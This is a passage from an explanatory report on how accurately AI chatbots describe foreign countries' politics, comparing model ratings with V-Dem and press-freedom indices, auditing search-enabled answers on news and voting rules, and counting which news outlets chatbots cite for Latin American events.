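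*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more directly political test, which would check whether models know where German parties stand. It would use the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voting guide, at four federal elections. A model would need to know how the parties' positions differ, which it could not learn from a list of events. The test would cover only what parties tell voters before an election, and a party may act quite differently in government.

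## How model judgements compare with those of country experts

Some political questions, such as how independent Mexico's Supreme Court justices are, are matters of judgement and can't be looked up. Researchers usually test a model on such questions by comparing its answers with those of people who study the country. The largest collection of expert judgements comes from V-Dem, the project that classes Mexico as an electoral autocracy.

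### How V-Dem rates a country

V-Dem asks experts on each country a long list of questions with fixed answers. One asks how many of the major print and broadcast outlets routinely criticise the government. The options, slightly shortened, are:

- 0: none
- 1: only a few marginal outlets
- 2: some important outlets, but other important ones never do
- 3: all major outlets, at least occasionally

About six experts answer each question for each country. Two experts who know the same facts may still choose different numbers, because one considers a regional newspaper important and the other thinks it marginal. V-Dem therefore combines the answers with a statistical model that estimates how strict each expert is and how each one understands the steps of the scale, and corrects for both. For example, if an expert consistently gives lower ratings than colleagues, a 1 from that expert may count for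 nearly as much as a 2 from someone else.

The corrected rating is still an opinion, so a model's rating isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from V-Dem's. Some political scientists suspect that V-Dem's experts have become too pessimistic and see a worldwide decline in democracy that more factual measures don't show, though others dispute this.

### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2026), Weidmann, Faulborn and García put V-Dem's questions to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In each prompt, they gave a country's name, the year 2023, and the question and answer options in V-Dem's own words, and asked for a number with no explanation. The article covers 171 countries and 53 indicators (the things V-Dem rates). Their March 2025 preprint had 54 indicators, ranging from freedom from torture to the independence of the high court. The study cost less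 than €150, and they estimate that human experts would have cost tens of thousands.

For each country, the team measured how closely a model's ratings correlated with V-Dem's across indicators. The correlation averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama, so the models' ratings reflected fairly well which parts of a country's politics the experts rated high or low. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because V-Dem's scales differ in length. A country at the top of every scale gets a 3 on some and a 4 on others, and a model that gives it top marks throughout will reproduce that pattern.

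A correlation can stay high even when every rating is too high or too low, so Weidmann and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the models' ratings and the experts'. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than the experts', and it rated about 80% of countries lower. Llama's were 0.5 points higher, and it rated 97% of countries higher. On scales with four or five options, half a point is equivalent to raising half of the ratings by one step.

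The models' ratings differed most from the experts' where the experts disagreed with each other. In the preprint, experts' ratings of Switzerland and Denmark had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 points, compared with about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Experts tended to disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries, and wealth and level of democracy together accounted for about 59% of the variation in disagreement. Both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly where the experts agreed. As disagreement grew, GPT-4o's ratings fell below the experts' and Llama's rose above them.

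The scales partly explain Llama's pattern, because a model can hardly overrate a country whose ratings are already near the maximum. GPT-4o had plenty of room to underrate such countries, though, and it did not. An outside reader is probably more likely to need help with Rwanda than with Denmark, and on a country like Rwanda, GPT-4o would tend to be too harsh by the experts' standards and Llama too kind.

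The team looked more closely at two countries where one model did badly. On El Salvador, GPT-4o was fairly close to the experts and Llama was much further away. On Niger, Llama was close and GPT-4o was too pessimistic on nearly everything. In both countries, the gaps were about as large on questions with easily observed answers, such as whether the state bans particular parties, as on harder ones, such as whether wealth brings political power. If missing information were the main problem, the gaps should have been smaller where the answers are easy to observe.

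Averaging the two models' ratings removes most of the overall difference from V-Dem. The calculation is simple:

(−0.28 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = +0.11

This works only because the two models err in opposite directions. If the second model had also been too pessimistic, by 0.50 points, the average would have been 0.39 points too low, which is worse than using GPT-4o alone. Cancelling out the errors therefore requires knowing which way each model errs, and that can only be found by comparing the models' ratings with those of experts.

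### Newer models and recent changes

In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test on three newer systems. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model from Alibaba. JEV, from a company called TypeSafe, produces no text and instead assigns a probability to each answer in a fixed list. The study also recalculated the results for the two older models:

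| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference in points | Exact matches, all ratings | Exact matches, ratings changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |

The newer systems' ratings are closer to V-Dem's on average, but the progress is otherwise modest. GPT-6 Luna is no better than GPT-4o at telling a country's stronger points from its weaker ones. All three newer systems come within one step of V-Dem's rating about 90% of the time. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B are inexpensive models that ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

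All three newer systems rate countries lower than the experts do. Their average difference is −0.14, which is further from zero than GPT-6 Luna's alone. Averaging GPT-4o and Llama reduces the overall difference, but the correlation of the averaged ratings is only 0.64, about the same as GPT-4o's. The averaged ratings are closer to V-Dem's general level but not much better at showing which of a country's institutions are weak.

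The last column covers the 877 of 9,041 ratings that had changed since the previous year. It matters most to someone who asks about a country because it is in the news. Every model did much worse on these ratings. Llama matched 29% of them, not far above the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options. The models' information may be out of date. Another possibility is that ratings change most often in unstable countries, which experts also find hard to rate. A rating that has just moved from one step to the next is also a borderline case for anyone.

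Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem ratings published after their two models' training text ended, but Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the newer systems could have seen those ratings in training. A model that had memorised the ratings should match them equally well whether or not they had changed. The newer systems matched changed ratings 14 to 18 percentage points less often than unchanged ones, so memorising the 2023 figures probably explains little of their performance. They may still have learned from earlier years' ratings, most of which were the same.

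Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness over longer periods. Models scored the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, decade by decade. For France, the civil society scores had a correlation of 0.87 with V-Dem's index, but the correlation between changes from one decade to the next was only 0.40. For China, the figures were 0.89 and 0.66. A model's scores can correctly show that civil society grew stronger over two centuries and still be unreliable about when it did. Songhori also treats agreement with V-Dem as consistency with expert opinion rather than proof of accuracy, because the models' training data almost certainly included V-Dem's data.

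The models' confidence is a poor guide to which ratings are right. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen ratings an average probability of 91%, but they matched V-Dem's only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to how often its ratings matched. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities, and a rating or verdict in an answer looks the same whether the model gave it a high or low probability.

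### Press freedom in 180 countries

V-Dem's questions cover a whole political system. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) examined press freedom alone, in more depth, in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models’ Underestimation of Press Freedom*. They had six models answer the 117-question survey that Reporters Without Borders gives to journalists, researchers and human rights defenders for its World Press Freedom Index. The models answered it for 180 countries, and the researchers converted the answers to scores out of 100 using nearly the same method as the index.

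All six models rated press freedom lower than the index did:

| Model | Developer's country | Countries rated lower than in the index | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini | United States | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen | China | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 89% | −16.6 |
| Mistral | France | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.6 |

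The models marked down the freest countries most. According to the line that Loaiza and colleagues fitted to ChatGPT's scores, a country with 90 points in the index would get about 67 from ChatGPT, a drop of 23, while one with 30 would get about 18, a drop of 12. The paper calls this a paradox, but it can also be described as the models using a narrower range of scores than the index. Falcon is the extreme case, with scores that rose by only about a third of a point for each extra point in the index, as one would expect from a model that knows little about most countries and gives them all middling scores.

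Five of the six models, all except Mistral, scored their developer's country higher than their usual strictness would predict. DeepSeek gave China nearly 20 points more than the index did, and Gemini and ChatGPT marked the United States down less than they did comparable countries. Each of these results concerns a single country, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that models generally give low scores.

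GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with V-Dem's experts on countries like Denmark, but ChatGPT was harshest on the countries with the freest press. The questionnaires may explain the difference. V-Dem describes each step of its scales in words, and a well-functioning democracy clearly fits the top description on many of them. The press freedom score adds up answers to 117 questions, so a model that often chooses the second-best answer can take many points off a country even if none of its answers is very critical.

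The audit also used only one index and one wording of each question. Reporters Without Borders doesn't publish scores for individual questions, so the team could compare only the totals for five categories, such as law and safety, and couldn't tell from those which answers caused the gap.

### What opposite errors say about the training text

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the models' harsh judgements of free countries come from the training text. Journalists in a free country can report threats to the press, and bad news spreads further than good news. In other countries, state censors suppress such reports. The training text might therefore contain more reports of threats to the press in free countries than in censored ones. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not examine any training text.

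GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 err in opposite directions. One rates most countries lower than V-Dem's experts do, and the other rates nearly all of them higher. This is hard to explain by training text alone, because both models come from American companies and probably learned from much of the same English-language web, though the companies may have chosen different text. A shortage of text about Rwanda can explain why both models are further from the experts on Rwanda than on Denmark, but not why they err in opposite directions.

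One possible reason is that the models differ in strictness, as human raters do. When 12 models scored the same student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Strictness can also vary with how the questions are presented. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to rate online comments as hateful.

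Differences in strictness would fit several of the V-Dem results. Strict and lenient raters differ most on borderline cases, which are probably common in the countries that experts disagree about. Strictness would also affect easy-to-observe indicators as much as hidden ones, as happened with El Salvador and Niger. Researchers could test this explanation by having both models rate a written description of an invented country, which survey researchers call an anchoring vignette. If Llama still gave the higher ratings, the difference could not come from its training data about a real country.

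Models can also agree on the facts but interpret the question differently. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine American and Chinese models place parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models disagreed most about Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and now runs the country. On a scale from opposing the regime to supporting it, five models put the group at −9 or −10 and four put it between +7 and +8. Both sets of models gave the same facts in their explanations, but they disagreed about whether "the regime" meant the one the group had toppled or the one it now leads. Each set included American and Chinese models.

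Gara had three language-model coders classify the 22 widest disagreements on this scale. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts, and the rest to confusion over definitions. Clearer wording helps somewhat. When two of the models received written definitions of the scales, their scores moved by an average of 1.8 points and became more alike. An outside reader who asks whether a party "supports the regime" may not know that the phrase has two meanings. If a model picks one without saying so, its answer will seem clear but may be misleading.

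The nine models agreed closely overall, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Gara stresses that this does not measure accuracy, because models that learned from overlapping text can make the same mistakes. Independent human experts have not yet checked the placements.

The training text may still push models towards pessimism. Of the 11 systems in the V-Dem and press freedom tests, only Llama 3.1 rates countries higher on average than the experts do. Critical reporting on the web could explain the other models' lower ratings, but so could post-training that makes models less likely to praise governments. Earlier experiments with scripted Chinese news showed that training text can change a model's judgement of a country. Llama's ratings suggest that other parts of a model's development can outweigh any slant from web text.

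### Written answers about 15 countries

People who ask a chatbot about a country usually get paragraphs rather than ratings. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, had experts judge such paragraphs. It covered two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, including elections and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, health care and drug use in Romania, and judicial reform in Mexico.

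One group of experts wrote or checked a short reference paragraph on each topic. In 2025, a second group asked the free versions of eight chatbots for brief descriptions, in English and in local languages. This group scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality (avoiding partisan language), tone (suitability for professional use), factuality (accuracy of names, dates, figures and causes) and balance (fair treatment of the different sides).

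These are the highest and lowest country averages that the study reports:

| Quality | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | United Kingdom 4.69, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 3.75 |
| Tone | United Kingdom 4.56, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 4.00 |
| Factuality | Brazil and Egypt 4.38, Canada and Japan 4.25 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia 3.75 to 3.81 |
| Balance | Brazil 4.12, Spain 3.94 | Peru 3.38, France and India 3.50 |

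The chatbots described institutions well but were vaguer about people, scandals and disputes. On Romanian health care, they correctly described a hospital-centred system with low spending and too few staff. They mostly left out the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to bring their own supplies, which explain much of the public's distrust. A reader who doesn't know Romania might conclude that the health system is short of money but otherwise uncontroversial. On Egypt, several mentioned tightly controlled elections and the 2019 amendments that extended presidential terms, but they were less consistent about how the state disqualifies or imprisons challengers. On French secularism, they often explained the principle but not the 2004, 2010 and 2021 laws that people argue about.

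Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots may reinforce existing inequalities in information, because they do best on countries with plenty of English-language coverage and well-documented institutions. The study's figures only partly support this. Egypt and Brazil share the highest factuality score, and France has the same low score for balance as India. The countries with overall averages above 4.10 are the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt. Yet when the conclusion names the United Kingdom, Spain, Canada and Japan as better served than Indonesia, Argentina and Peru, it leaves out Brazil and Egypt, which don't fit the argument.

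The study attributes the good answers on LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt to decades of human rights reports and international journalism. That is plausible, and it suggests that documentation of a particular issue matters more than a country's wealth or region. But the study didn't measure how much documentation exists on any topic, so almost any result could fit the theory, since one could judge how well documented a topic is by how good the answers are.

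The choice of topics makes the countries even harder to compare. The researchers picked different topics for each country, based on political importance rather than at random. The United Kingdom's were immigration and the National Health Service, which the chatbots described very well. If the researchers had asked about political corruption in Britain and health care in Spain, the two countries' scores might have been quite different. Social policy topics averaged 4.13 overall, compared with 3.98 for historical memory and corruption.

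The scores also seem to come from very few judgements. Every country average in the table is consistent with a mean of 16 whole-number scores, one for each of the eight chatbots on each of the two topics. If so, Egypt's lead over Mexico on factuality is a total of nine or ten points across 16 scores. Scores varied more between chatbots than between countries. Overall chatbot averages ranged from 3.63 for Meta AI to 4.59 for Grok, whereas most countries were within about half a point of one another.

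The study doesn't report how much its evaluators agreed. V-Dem collects about six opinions on each question, partly to detect and adjust for strict experts. In this study, a strict evaluator for Mexico and a generous one for Egypt could have produced the same gap in factuality even if the chatbots were equally accurate about both countries.

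## How accurate chatbots with web search are on local news and elections

In most of the tests described so far, models answered from memory. A chatbot that searches the web can look up when Mexico next elects judges, if someone has published the date and the search finds it. If searching usually works, gaps in the training text should matter much less.

### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested this on news that was too recent for any model to have memorised. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote 25 questions per service in the service's own language. The wrong options resembled the right one, for example by giving a nearby figure. All six chatbots then answered the same questions on the same day, with search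 switched on:

| Model | US and Canada | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% |

Four of the six models exceeded 90% accuracy overall. Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by less than a percentage point, possibly because it was answering questions it had written. Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services.

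Search seems to have created this gap between English and Hindi. Without it, models scored near 60% on the Hindi questions, about as well as on the English ones. Turning search on raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local affairs, transport and education, which the chatbots found harder in every language. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the team compared stories on the same topic. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have steered them towards English pages. Someone searching from Norway might have the same problem.

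The scores are for BBC services, not individual countries. The Arabic service covers many countries, so its 89% could include a much lower score for Yemen than for Egypt. The questions also went well beyond politics, to subjects such as a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur and the ratings of the TV drama *Dawson's Creek*.

On one day in April 2026, the team asked the chatbots the same questions with and without five possible answers to choose from, and three model judges graded the written answers. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. The drop varied by model and language, and reached 32 percentage points for GPT-5 in Arabic. Most people ask chatbots questions without supplying possible answers, so the lower figure is a better guide to the accuracy they will get. It may still be too high, because the questions gave the date and described the event precisely.

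### Why the searches failed

The team used three models to classify the chatbots' errors, and could classify 1,497 of them. In 39% of these, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a page on the right subject but with different details. It misread a correct page in only 3%. These shares are approximate because all three models gave the same classification for only 55% of the errors.

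Closely related pages can mislead a chatbot, as they did on a question about floods in Morocco. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated around 180,000 people from Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, one of them from a Ukrainian news agency, and chose 10,000 because 50,000 was not among the options. The reports may have been accurate when they appeared, but GPT-5 presented 50,000 as the total.

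The test measures agreement with one article, so some of the answers it counts as errors may not be false. BBC Hindi gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources say 10–12%, and the test counted only 7% as correct. Grok calculated an average audience of 4.95 million for *Dawson's Creek* from season-by-season figures and was marked wrong because the BBC had written "about six million". Many figures in political reporting, such as the size of a protest, depend on who counted, and an outside reader who gets only one may not realise that there are others.

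Questions based on BBC stories are also easier to answer because other outlets often report the same facts. Claude never cited the BBC, whose site restricts AI crawlers, yet got 90% of the questions right. When only one provincial newspaper covers a dispute in a state assembly, a chatbot that misses the article has nowhere else to find the answer. Even in this favourable test, outright failures to find a page were concentrated in questions about very local details and little-known people.

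### When a chatbot doesn't search

A chatbot can also answer from memory when it could have searched. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with questions about government services, such as who qualifies for a benefit or when a fee is due. Experts chose 576 official web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia, and a Claude model wrote 4,097 questions from them. Each question had eight options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no others. Ten models had access to the same search service, but using it was optional.

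The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions, so the answers could be found by searching. The models averaged 66% on questions about federal government and 57% on local government.

To find out why a model had failed, the team asked it the same question again with search switched off and the right page supplied. If the answer was still wrong, the model had failed to understand the page. If it was now right, the team checked whether the model had searched the first time and whether it had retrieved that page. On average, the model never searched in 34.5% of failures, and searched but missed the page in 37.6%. Fewer than 5% of any model's failures came from misunderstanding the page. In most of the remaining cases, the model had retrieved the right page but still answered wrongly.

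The 72.1% is close to the retrieval share in the BBC test, but nearly half of it comes from cases where the model didn't search at all. It may also overstate how much improving search would help, because a model that found the same rule on a different official page but misapplied it would count as having missed the page. Searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers either. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time and had the lowest score, 45%, while Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of the questions and scored 62%.

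For some models, search makes up for weak knowledge of local matters. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and was about two points more accurate on the local ones. Claude Haiku searched for both kinds but was 22.5 points less accurate on the local ones. Allowing several searches also helps. Across the ten models, supplying the results of a single search improved accuracy by less than one point over memory alone, while letting the models run their own searches improved it by ten.

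The tendency to search less for national questions could be a problem for the Norwegian reader. Mexico's judicial elections are a widely covered national subject, and a model that answers from memory may well give 2027 as the date of the next one, which was correct before the 2026 amendment.

### Journalists' verdicts on whole answers

An answer can give the correct date but misattribute a quotation or present opinion as fact. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC therefore had journalists judge entire answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about news and current affairs.

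The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, counting missing or misleading attribution as well as factual errors. According to the release that Library Learning Space reposted, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. In the BBC test a few months later, newer Gemini models were among the most accurate, partly because that test scored only whether the answer was right.

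The BBC's first study, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers about BBC content. The second study reports some improvement, but it covered many more broadcasters, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

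### Voting rules in the United States

American elections are a useful comparison because they get more coverage than almost any others. In June 2026, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about voting in ten states. They asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones per state, each in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers they had prepared from official sources.

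In English, 71% of these answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time.

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona normally gives voters five business days after a federal election to fix a problem with their ballot signature, but a temporary law makes it five calendar days in 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline. Several said the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, a rule that changed in 2024. These are the same kind of mistake as giving 2027 for Mexico's next judicial election, and they happened with search switched on. The old rules may still be on many pages, including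 official ones.

What a person learns also depends on how specific their question is. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by post, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A person has to know a rule exists to ask about it directly, and people usually won't know of similar rules in an unfamiliar country.

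In Spanish, accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and outdated or wrong ones rose to 18%. GPT-5.5 fell only to 82%, but Muse Spark fell to 38%. Most of the difference came from omissions. The chatbots cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, so a worse choice of pages probably isn't the main cause. The study didn't test other languages, but someone asking about Mexico in Norwegian is in a similar position, because few of the relevant documents are in Norwegian.

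Answers that cited no source were especially poor. Only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbots had probably not searched the web for these answers, which would fit the results from *CIVI*.

A second audit found a similar error rate. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, about 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

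Neither figure is an error rate for the whole country. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or controversies, and asked each question once. They also accessed five of their six chatbots through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. Products can also change during an audit. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links in early February 2026, partway through the study, apparently more often for election questions.

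### Elections in other countries

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes similar problems in the United Kingdom. The fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But several models presented rules for one part of the country as if they applied to all of it, and some gave outdated policies as current. A reader in Mexico probably won't notice, as a reader in Scotland might, that an answer describes English rules.

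Other audits examine which parties the answers mention rather than how accurate the answers are. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent four search engines and two chatbots questions that named no party, such as which parties were best. The chatbots gave 128 answers in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. ChatGPT, which had no web access in the test, mentioned radical-right parties and politicians more often than those of any other political family. Overall, the chatbots were more balanced than the search engines.

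Chatbots that mention a party often are not necessarily biased, since the party may be in the news because it is rising in the polls. The team therefore compared the mentions with past election results, polls and media coverage, and still found some evidence that chatbots over-represented the far right and the Greens. An answer that over-represents some parties could mislead a reader unfamiliar with the country about which parties matter most, even if every statement in it is true.

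AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots on three German state elections in 2024, but limited access to data greatly restricted its work on every chatbot except Microsoft's Copilot.

None of these audits covers an election in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The expert study of 15 countries, which included Egypt's elections, comes closest. American error rates are a poor guide to such countries, because chatbots may do worse where election authorities publish little online but may get the rules right more often where there is one national law instead of 50 sets of state laws. Outside readers may also care less about the voting rules than about whether the count is honest, which none of the American tests covered.

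### Questions that contain a mistake

The Norwegian reader might ask, "Why did Claudia Sheinbaum propose electing Mexico's judges?" Her predecessor, López Obrador, proposed it, but a chatbot could still answer with a plausible account of Sheinbaum's motives.

Suzgun and colleagues tested errors of this sort by changing one detail in questions about real events, such as who did something or when. This is where accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. Four models answered 100 altered questions each, all in English and from the US and Canada service. The team also recorded how often a model pointed out or corrected the false detail:

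| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

With six options, guessing would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 correctly gave the son's birth name but didn't mention that he was alive, so a reader would still have believed he was dead.

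Whether a model notices a false detail (the first column) probably matters more to a reader than whether it chooses the right option (the second). In the published examples, the right option was "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", so a model could explain the mistake clearly and still lose the point by choosing another option. Claude noticed 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time. In an ordinary conversation, its warning would be useful if it appeared in the reply. Grok often chose the right option without commenting on the false detail, which would leave the reader's mistake uncorrected.

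The American election audit seems to contradict these results. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as non-citizen voting or tampering with machines, the chatbots refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 1–2%. A model did most of the grading, but analysts checked a sample and found the grading at least 92% accurate.

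The difference probably lies in the kind of falsehood. Fact-checkers and journalists have written at length about claims of fraud in American elections, so a search finds the rebuttal along with the claim, but nobody fact-checks every small mix-up, such as crediting the wrong president with a reform. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots did better on specific, well-known allegations than on vaguer ones. In North Carolina, five of the six chatbots failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots.

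An outside reader's mistakes are more likely to resemble the altered news questions than famous conspiracy theories. The exact percentages may not apply to that reader's questions, because the researchers designed the alterations to be subtle and tested no other language or region. Chatbots could also struggle with well-known falsehoods in countries with few fact-checkers, where a rumour that every resident has heard may have no published rebuttal, especially in English.

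## Which sources chatbots cite about a country

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds determine whose account of a country the reader gets, even if every fact in the answer is correct. An answer about Mexico's judges could draw on a Mexico City newspaper, an American news agency or the president's press office, and each would stress different things. Researchers have counted the links chatbots return for several parts of the world, but a link is only rough evidence of where an answer came from, since a model can cite a page it hardly used or use a page without citing it.

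### News outlets in nine Latin American countries

Kerche and colleagues made the most thorough of these counts in their audit of November 2026. They took 1,901 events from late April to late May 2025 from GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage. The events concerned Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti, and ranged from heavily covered to obscure. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each headline into a question someone might search for.

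The team put the questions to three search engines and four language models with web search, as if they came from four kinds of user:

| User | Location | Language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The country concerned | Spanish, Portuguese or French |
| Tourist | The country concerned | English |
| Diaspora | United States | Spanish, Portuguese or French |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

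This took 49,207 requests. The Norwegian reader who asks about Mexico in English most resembles the foreigner.

The team measured what share of the news outlets in each response came from the country concerned. They also calculated an "effective number" of outlets, which is lower when a system keeps returning to the same few. If two responses are chosen at random, and one outlet is then picked at random from each, the effective number is 1/C, where C is the probability that the two outlets are the same.

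For example, a chatbot might give half of its citations to one newspaper and spread the rest evenly over 50 others, so that each of the 50 gets 1%. Then:

C = 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255

1/C ≈ 3.9

This chatbot cites 51 outlets, but it repeats the same ones as much as if it cited about four outlets equally often.

These are the results for locals and foreigners. The effective numbers are for events in a single country, and the last two columns compare each model's share of domestic outlets with the average search engine's, in percentage points:

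| System | Effective outlets, local | Effective outlets, foreigner | Domestic share, local | Domestic share, foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | | |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | | |
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | | |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | −9.5 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | −11.6 | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | −3.6 | +3.4 |

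For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the models. For foreign users, two models returned slightly more domestic outlets than the search engines, one returned slightly fewer, and Claude's difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

For a foreigner asking in English from the United States, every model drew on far fewer outlets than every search engine. The comparison was mixed for locals, and Google's results were more repetitive than Claude's or Grok's.

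GPT-4o mini also seems to have used much the same outlets for every country. Its effective number of outlets for foreigners was 11.8 within a single country and 13.7 across all nine, while Google's rose from 79.9 to 124.0. If GPT-4o mini had cited different outlets for each country, its number across all nine would have been many times its number for one.

The effective number doesn't account for whether the outlets did their own reporting. Twenty newspapers that print the same Associated Press story count as twenty outlets, so a search engine's longer list may be less varied than it appears.

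The choice of events also affects the domestic shares. One question was about who had called for the release of an American air force veteran held in Venezuela. Grok's first six sources were five American outlets and one Indian one, which is reasonable for a question about an American family's campaign. Another event classed as Venezuelan was a Texas judge's order against deportations, which is local news for American newspapers. Such events lower the domestic share for both search engines and models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 41.3% figure.

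The share of cited sources that were domestic varied widely by country. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% for local users, and the share was generally higher for countries with more websites registered under their own address ending. For Haiti, the audit used French as the local language, although most Haitians speak Creole.

The four models were old by the time the audit appeared, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small, cheap models even when new. The team used them through developer interfaces rather than the public apps. For GPT-4o mini they could count only the links it cited, while for the others they counted every page retrieved. Newer models often run several searches per question, which might bring in more outlets or just more pages from the same ones. The team didn't check whether the answers were right.

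### Humanitarian questions about Africa

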